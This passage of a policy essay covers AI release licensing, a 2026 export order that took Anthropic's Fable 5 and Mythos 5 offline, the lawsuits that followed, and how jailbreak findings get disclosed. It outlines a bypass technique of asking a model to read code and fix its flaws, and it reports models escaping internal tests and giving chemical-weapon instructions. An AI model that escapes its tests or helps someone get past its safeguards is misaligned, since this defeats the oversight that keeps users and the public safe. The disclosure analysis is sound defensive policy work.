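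Release licensing has a better chance in court, they argue, because it sets conditions for release without banning a subject. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to require permission for some kinds of expression, such as showing a film, if the scheme has four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

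The Commerce Department's June 2026 order did badly by this measure. The military intelligence rule used the standard of "an unacceptable risk", Anthropic would have had to overcome a presumption of denial, and Congress had exempted export decisions from ordinary judicial review. If a court decided that offering a model to the public was protected expression, the order would be hard to defend.

Mark and Scher also suggest that a licensing law might not need all four safeguards if it was "content-neutral", meaning that it applied regardless of what anyone said, like a limit on loudspeakers at night. A ban on discussing one topic would not qualify. A content-neutral law needs only a substantial connection to an important public interest. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important, so preventing an AI catastrophe should qualify easily.

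The weakest step in Mark and Scher's argument is describing safety tests as limits on a model's conduct, such as seeking power or deceiving its users, when most of what a language model does is produce text. An examiner who fails a model because it explains how to grow a dangerous virus is objecting to the subject of its answers. Mark and Scher concede that a court may see it this way, and that preventing help with biological weapons will probably require filters based on content. Required safety training could also affect harmless speech. They cite an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations.

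Cyber tests are easier to defend in court than biological ones, because an examiner can measure whether a model breaks into a test network without judging the content of its output. This advantage applies more to a law modelled on Executive Order 14409, which calls for tests of cyber capabilities, than to a broad review of "national security risks".

If a court treated the tests as content-based, the government would have to show that they were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher's main precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching two designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. A licensing agency could similarly argue that it need not wait for a disaster.

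The law in *Holder* covered help given to named groups or coordinated with them, and left people free to speak independently. A developer that releases a model to the public is not working with terrorists, and nearly all of the model's users are harmless. The precedent supports taking future harm seriously, but gives less support to restricting everyone's access because a few people might misuse the model.

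Mark and Scher think officials could not adopt these policies on their own authority. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act to make nuclear research secret, and it would need to pass a new law for AI. Any of the three proposals now before Congress would address that problem for model releases.

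### Learning that an order exists

The recipient of a secret order knows about it, but other people it affects may not, and they cannot challenge an order they do not know exists. Customers seldom learn that the FBI has obtained their records with a national security letter. A security company may not learn that officials considered it as a trusted partner and rejected it.

Suspicion is not enough to bring a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a foreign surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue, since they could not show that interception had happened or was certainly about to happen. They could not get the evidence they needed because the government kept it secret.

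AI customers could easily end up in the same position. If a model starts refusing questions about network security, its users cannot tell whether the developer made the change for commercial reasons or because an official telephoned to ask for it. Fable 5's customers avoided this problem in June 2026 because Anthropic announced the order.

### Customers and staff who never received the order

One of those customers was Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the order. Its platform depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).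 It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against it in the meantime.

A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would relieve. Anthropic would have met this test easily, but it did not join the suit. When reporters asked about the case, it pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic had the strongest claim, but it also had good reason not to sue, because it was negotiating with the officials who could restore its products.

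Legion had a fairly strong claim to standing. Its complaint asserted a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government could have replied that Anthropic, not the Commerce Department, had cut Legion off, since the order did not bar American customers. But the order covered Legion's Canadian developers, and Anthropic shut down the models under threat of prosecution.

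The Supreme Court has accepted this kind of indirect injury as grounds to sue. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), it allowed fuel producers to challenge California's emission rules, which applied to carmakers, because the rules would reduce fuel sales. The same reasoning would probably have let Legion sue over an order addressed to its supplier.

Customers might also claim a right to receive information. In 1976 the Supreme Court let consumers challenge a Virginia law that barred pharmacists from advertising prices. Mark and Scher think listeners' rights are perhaps the best argument for protecting what language models write. No court has yet decided whether the right to receive information includes a right to keep using a particular model.

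Anthropic's foreign employees had an even clearer injury, because the order barred them from models they worked on. But an engineer on a work visa may hesitate to sue the government that issued the visa. Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access while evaluating the models, but a government body is unlikely to take an ally to court over a dispute diplomats can settle.

### What remains of judicial review

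A plaintiff with standing also needs a legal ground for the challenge. People who challenge federal agencies usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge cancel a decision that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers or breaks required procedures. But Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from these judicial review provisions.

According to MLex, Legion nevertheless cited the Administrative Procedure Act, along with the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which protects "informational materials". The government would probably have asked the judge to dismiss the Administrative Procedure Act claim. Legion could then have argued that the Commerce Department had plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Judges sometimes hear such claims even when a statute limits ordinary review, but the plaintiff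 must show that the agency did more than adopt a debatable reading of the law. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass" because they rarely succeed.

This would make the June order harder to challenge. The advisory opinions on remote software and section 4817's public comment requirement suggest that the department misread its powers, but a judge might not consider the error extreme enough to intervene. The judge would also have less opportunity to ask whether banning every foreign user was a reasonable response to one bypass.

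Constitutional claims are harder for Congress to exclude, and courts rarely read a statute as barring them unless it does so clearly. Anthropic could therefore still have argued that the order restricted speech, punished the company for its opinions or denied it a fair hearing. A customer with no dispute with the government would have had little basis for arguing that it was punished for its opinions.

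### Evidence the plaintiff cannot see

If a case proceeds, the government can invoke the state-secrets privilege to withhold information whose disclosure would endanger national security, even if the plaintiff cannot win without it. The judge may dismiss the case if it cannot continue safely without that information. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the government recently defeated a patent and copyright suit over object-identification software this way.

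The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), shows the danger of accepting the government's secrecy claims too readily. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians who died sued for negligence. The government refused to produce the accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the government declassified it decades later, it contained evidence of poor maintenance and little about the secret equipment.

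In a case about an AI model, the government would have a better reason to withhold a working bypass than to withhold its explanation of why the bypass was serious. A judge could read both in private and order officials to give the plaintiff a summary. Lawyers with clearances could see more, although they might face the same difficulty as *The Progressive*'s lawyers.

The developer would also have its own evidence. Anthropic could use its tests of eight other models to show that attackers could already achieve the reported results. Legion had no such tests and no access to the models' internal safeguards. It could describe how the order harmed its business, but it could hardly dispute the danger that officials said the order prevented.

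### Withdrawal before judgment

Legion never reached that stage. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said the dispute was about whether an agency could act "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane represented Legion, which may have influenced the firm's criticisms of Anthropic's settlement.

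Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a case can become moot when the government withdraws an order. But a temporary halt is not enough to make it moot. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had removed a man from the No Fly List, a secret list of people barred from commercial flights, and said it would not put him back based on the information then available. The Supreme Court let his case continue because the government had not shown that it would not relist him for similar conduct in future.

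Legion could have made the same argument. Lutnick had explicitly kept the power to restore the licence requirement, and customers could not control whether Anthropic would meet his conditions. Courts also make an exception for short-lived orders that are likely to affect the same plaintiff again, and few federal cases reach judgment in 18 days.

Mootness therefore would not clearly have ended the case. But Legion had its service back, and continuing would have meant paying lawyers to settle a principle that would benefit the whole industry. Similarly, a Dutch appeal court left the legal question undecided in Ron Fouchier's case because he had an export licence. Since Legion's case ended without a ruling, no court has decided whether using an AI model over the internet is an export, and the Commerce Department can rely on the same theory again.

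A company that wants a ruling could ask for compensation as well as cancellation, since a claim for past losses remains after an order ends. But the government can generally be sued for money only where Congress has consented. The Invention Secrecy Act allows such a claim, while the export statute has no comparable scheme for customers who lose a service.

### The public blacklisting of Anthropic

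Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons went very differently, partly because officials conducted it in public. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to let the Pentagon use Claude, the company's language model, for all lawful purposes.

At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth publicly declared the company a "supply chain risk" and banned military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction 17 days later.

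On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it the hearing it was due beforehand. She also found that the designation was arbitrary and broke the procurement statute. She cancelled both the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

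The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum written after two of them. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and had recorded no supply-chain risk before March. In court, the government no longer argued that Anthropic could secretly access models it had already delivered, and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than similar AI models. At a July hearing, after the government had released more documents, including emails between the two sides, Lin said the record had "gotten worse for the government" (FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026)).

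Unlike Legion, Anthropic was the direct target, could use the Administrative Procedure Act, and had officials' public statements as evidence of their motive. The one major claim it lost was that the government had acted outside its powers altogether, and a challenger to an export order may have to rely on that kind of argument. If the Pentagon had sent a classified letter instead of making announcements, Anthropic could still have shown that it had criticised the government, but proving that the criticism was the reason for the order would have been much harder.

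Even a public challenge could fail, however. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

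On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had acted within the statute and the Constitution, because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. The majority deferred to Hegseth's assessment, whereas Lin had found no genuine fear of sabotage in the evidence. The Pentagon could therefore still exclude Anthropic from procurement covered by the second statute, even though Lin had cancelled the wider boycott.

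Both disputes are unresolved. Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear its case, and by 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

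In April, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in the California case. The Ninth Circuit paused the appeal to wait for the Washington ruling, and the appeal was still pending in October. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's October summary of *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* mentions no separate appeal of the August judgment.

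## What other developers and researchers cannot learn

A person silenced by an order can sue and win the right to speak, but other researchers will already have lost time working without the hidden knowledge. They seldom know what they missed, so they don't sue over it. Economists have been able to estimate this loss for patent secrecy orders because the government eventually lifts many of them and patents cite the earlier inventions they build on.

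### Sealed patents in the Second World War

The Patent Office sealed about 11,200 applications during the war, roughly one in 25 filed. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, traced most of them through the records of three wartime agencies.

Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would mislead, because officials picked the more important inventions. Even after their time in secrecy, these patents collected over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Gross instead compared secret patents filed early in the programme with those filed late. Officials lifted nearly all the orders at once, on 30 November 1945, so an application from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy holds back later work, the early applications should have done worse than the late ones, relative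 to other patents of their own year and type. As a check, Gross ran the same comparison on about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

For companies without a contract from the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to be cited later. Patents that officials had considered but left open showed no such pattern. Contractors' patents didn't either, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers. Patent examiners added most citations at the time, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related but doesn't show that one inventor had read the other's work.

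The gap came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and it later faded. Gross takes this to mean that a generation of work based on the secret inventions was missing, though the inventions themselves were not permanently forgotten.

Companies that had a large share of their patent applications sealed under the orders were more likely to stop patenting in the same field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government contracts. Some companies may have kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets, but Gross doubts that this was the main response, because large companies would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

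To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched five catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that had entered patent titles during the war. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. The search covered only one company in one industry, and a competitor may have sold something that did the same job.

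The programme seems to have kept the technology out of print. Gross counted how often new terms from patent titles appeared in other patents and in Google Books. Terms from secret patents were no more common than other new terms until 1945, when their use jumped. But a spy's report would not appear in Google Books, so this is weak evidence that the orders kept anything from foreign governments. Other wartime rules also limited what people could publish. Gross left out the atomic bomb patents, which stayed secret much longer.

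### Secrecy orders since 1982

Results from a world war may not apply in peacetime. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the government had kept secret under the 1951 Act and later released.

Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so researchers studied the older patents that secret ones had cited. Suppose an engineer applies in 1985 to patent an improvement to a radar antenna patented in 1980, and receives a secrecy order. Other engineers can still build on the 1980 antenna, but they cannot learn from the improvement. If the improvement would have helped them, the 1980 patent should attract fewer new citations than a similar patent whose improvement anyone could read.

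The study matched each older patent linked to a secrecy order with others of the same class and year that had received the same number of citations before the order. The main comparison covered orders that lasted more than three years, with 505 linked patents and 1,244 matched ones. While the orders lasted, the linked patents received 1.35 fewer citations each, a loss of about 41% against an average of 3.31. The loss was 45% when the count ran for five more years, so inventors did not catch up after the secrecy ended.

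Every method showed a loss, but the size varied. A statistical model designed for small counts gives a loss of 29%, and counting later patents with similar wording, instead of citations, gives about 24%. Orders of less than a year served as a check. They could not have delayed publication, because the Patent Office took about two years to publish a patent anyway, and they had no measurable effect.

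Citations from organisations within 500 kilometres did not fall significantly, but those from more than 1,000 kilometres away fell by about a third. Engineers who work near one another probably pick up ideas without reading patents.

The study cannot include inventions that are still secret, which are likely to be the most sensitive. It also cannot separate the effect of the missing document from that of the inventor's silence at conferences and trade fairs. Inventors in sensitive fields may have kept inventing but stopped filing, which would look the same in the data. But the fall was at least as large among companies without defence contracts, which had less reason to expect an order.

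### From patents to safety findings

Neither percentage measures how much AI developers lose when a government hides a safety finding. Hiding an invention keeps other companies from building on it, but a company that never hears of a fault doesn't know to check for it and may go on exposing its users to it.

The patent studies measured the effect of years of secrecy. But AI companies release new models every few weeks or months, so even a month of secrecy can last from one release to the next.

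The result on distance probably does apply here. Researchers at the large Californian laboratories know one another and change employers, so they may hear about a fault even if the government orders it kept secret. A small developer in another country is less likely to hear about it, so official secrecy probably harms that developer most.

A government could hold back the dangerous part of an AI safety finding and still pass on much of the lesson, because a developer can often start testing for a fault after reading one sentence about it. This makes the loss from secrecy easier to avoid for AI than for patents, since most of a patent's value to other engineers is in the details.

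### What a rival could have known in June 2026

A private directive about an AI model can hide four things from other companies: the flaw, the test that revealed it, how serious a flaw must be to prompt an order, and the repair that satisfied the government. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days shows which of these became public, and how. Another developer's model could have the same weakness.

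| Date | What the rival could learn | What it still could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it find minor software flaws | Who had done it, and why officials thought it serious |
| 15 June | The report came from Amazon | Whether the bypass unlocked abilities like those of Mythos 5 |
| 16 June | The order's legal grounds and its stated fear of foreign military use | Any technical finding |
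| 26 June | Officials were satisfied with the safeguards for some users of Mythos 5 | What those safeguards were |
| 30 June | Results from eight other models, and a new filter that stops the technique | The threshold, and how good a filter officials had required |

Nearly all the technical information came from Anthropic. On the first night it explained that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. A rival could have tried something similar the next morning, but it would have lacked Amazon's exact prompts and relied on a company with an obvious interest in making the problem sound minor.

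Other accounts made the bypass sound much worse. On 15 June RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, described reports that it gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the think tank CNAS on 26 June, still called the severity contested and reported that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had got past the safeguards. If so, some rivals knew a good deal about the flaw from their own work, while the others had to work it out from the news.

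The missing threshold was a bigger problem. Anthropic had said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws without a bypass. The government did not say whether it feared what Anthropic's model produced or the fact that someone had defeated a safeguard. If it feared the output, GPT-5.5 was just as dangerous and OpenAI should have restricted it, but OpenAI had nothing to repair if the concern was the bypass, because GPT-5.5 had no safeguard against those requests. In June, Just Security had asked the Commerce Department to publish what steps would remove the threat and how likely other models were to share the weakness.

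The published repair did not settle the question either. Rivals could read that Anthropic's new filter stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases, but not whether 90% would have been enough. Fortune (2026) reported that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Engineers cannot test a model against so general a description. A developer unsure of the standard might copy the strictest filter it had heard of and block many harmless requests. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August warned that customers may see American models as unreliable if laboratories are "overcorrecting" in response to a process they can't see into (Office of Sen. Gillibrand).

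After the order ended, Anthropic published a detailed list of the requests that Fable 5's filters should block and a draft of its severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. In one example, a bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious. Today the same bypass would score zero, because every scanner can detect the flaw. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common rating system in November. A rival can now see how the industry would rate a bypass, but still can't see what rating would lead the government to act.

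The secrecy in June probably did little harm to rivals' users, since the flaws were minor and several models could find them. A rival with a serious version of the same fault would also have waited 18 days for a full account. That account came out then only because Anthropic was free to publish it and wanted to.

By contrast, when Hugging Face announced an attack on its systems the following month, on 16 July, OpenAI disclosed within days that its own models were responsible. By 4 August, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) had reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped from internal tests. More companies then disclosed incidents of their own, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Some of them might have done so anyway, but the order of events suggests that one frank account led others to check their own records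 or made it easier to admit what they had found.

### Warning companies without warning attackers

The main objection to sharing is that every company told of a flaw could leak it. The risk grows with the number of recipients, as in the unilateralist's curse. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a bypass, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with six recipients and 64% with 50. Even a repair can reveal a flaw, because attackers study software patches to work out what was fixed. Some developers are also in countries that the American government regards as adversaries.

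This is a good argument against sending everyone a working bypass, but a weaker one against telling them that one exists. According to CNAS, Britain's AI Security Institute needed only six hours in April 2026 to find a bypass for GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request, so capable attackers already assume that bypasses can be found.

CNAS proposes a way to warn companies while revealing even less. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, and the NSA would reproduce each reported bypass, test it on models from across the industry, judge how serious it was, and decide what to make public. Officials could then tell each developer only how its own model did. A developer whose model passed would learn nothing an attacker could use. If a model failed, its developer would need the details to repair it, which no other company could do.

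The scheme would not work as well for models that people have already downloaded, because developers can't repair every copy. It would also give the NSA early knowledge of each flaw, which cryptographers have good reasons to dislike.

### Five ways to share

Companies and governments already have several ways to pass on a lesson without publishing all of it.

| Arrangement | Who reports | Who receives the report | What the public later sees |
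|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Anyone who finds a flaw | The affected companies, often through a coordinator | An advisory after the repair |
| GOLD EAGLE | AI developers and infrastructure companies, by choice | Federal agencies, then software makers and operators | Advisories through the government's existing disclosure system |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, by law | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymous annual summary from 2027 |
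| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, by law | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing that the law requires |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies, by choice | The other members | General descriptions |

Coordinated disclosure has the longest record. Someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, allows a few months for a repair, and then publishes. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed such reports to every affected company and arranged the timing of publication, so no single company can keep a flaw secret permanently.

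Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies have been slow to adopt this for bypasses. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude bypasses from their programmes for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for bypasses that concern biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss even a repaired flaw without the company's consent, and neither agreement clearly allows them to warn another company whose model has the same flaw. A private contract can therefore stop other developers from learning about a flaw, as a government order can, and for longer than the June order did.

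In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a bypass that worked across many dangerous subjects. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. This is one researcher's experience. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for a living, so both have an interest in better reporting channels. But readers can easily check their account of the companies' published terms.

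They are more positive about the programme Anthropic set up for cyber bypasses of Fable 5 after the June order. Anyone can report a bypass without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. In July, university researchers also released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC. It will help only if the AI companies respond.

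GOLD EAGLE is the government's attempt to handle the many software flaws that AI models now find. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and CISA. Officials check the reports, remove duplicates and decide which flaws are most urgent. They then notify software makers through a platform that Carnegie Mellon runs, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's guide. Industry groups can pass the information on. WaterISAC, the group for water utilities, says in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it is taking part and will send its members what it can.

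In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said that the clearinghouse had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no results. Companies also have reasons to hesitate to take part. The 2015 law that protects them from liability when they share cyber threat information was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. The terms for joining GOLD EAGLE are among the documents Protect Democracy is suing to obtain.

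Even a successful GOLD EAGLE would leave a gap. It is meant to repair flaws that AI models find in ordinary software, such as browsers or control systems. In June it could have passed on the software flaws that Fable 5 found, but it was not designed to tell other AI developers that their own models' safeguards might fail in the same way.

The legal duties to report incidents would not have covered the June bypass either. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Such an incident must generally involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, though the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control. The EU's definition of a serious incident likewise depends on harm. Neither definition covers a bypass that a friendly researcher finds before anyone uses it, although a warning would help other developers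 most at that stage.

Information under these laws also flows mostly from companies to government, which slides by the Frontier Model Forum describe as typical of incident reporting. California's office can pass reports to other parts of government, but neither law requires officials to alert a developer whose model may have the same problem. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, and the first Californian summary may show whether they report much at all. But a summary that combines a year's incidents will come too late to help anyone fix a particular fault.

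The Frontier Model Forum is the information-sharing channel that best fits the June case. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists bypasses among the examples. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). Amazon could therefore have used this existing channel to tell Anthropic and the other four members about the bypass. Neither the Forum nor Amazon has said whether this happened.

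The evidence that the exchange works comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of bypasses and information about security flaws, and that this has helped them make their models safer. The update does not say how often members shared anything or how quickly others acted on it.

Developers outside the Forum, including SpaceXAI and every Chinese laboratory, get none of this. Gross points out that established companies can profit from secrecy that holds back their competitors, and a members-only exchange could have the same effect. A neutral custodian, like the one that holds Microsoft's protein-design data, could let smaller developers apply for the same warnings.

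It would not be hard to find out which of these arrangements works. For each serious bypass, a coordinator could record which developers had the same fault, when each heard about it, and when each repaired it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish aggregate figures like these, including the average repair time for each model. Comparing developers who received a warning with those who did not would give a direct estimate of the harm secrecy does, measured in days of exposure rather than lost citations, and nobody would have to publish a bypass.
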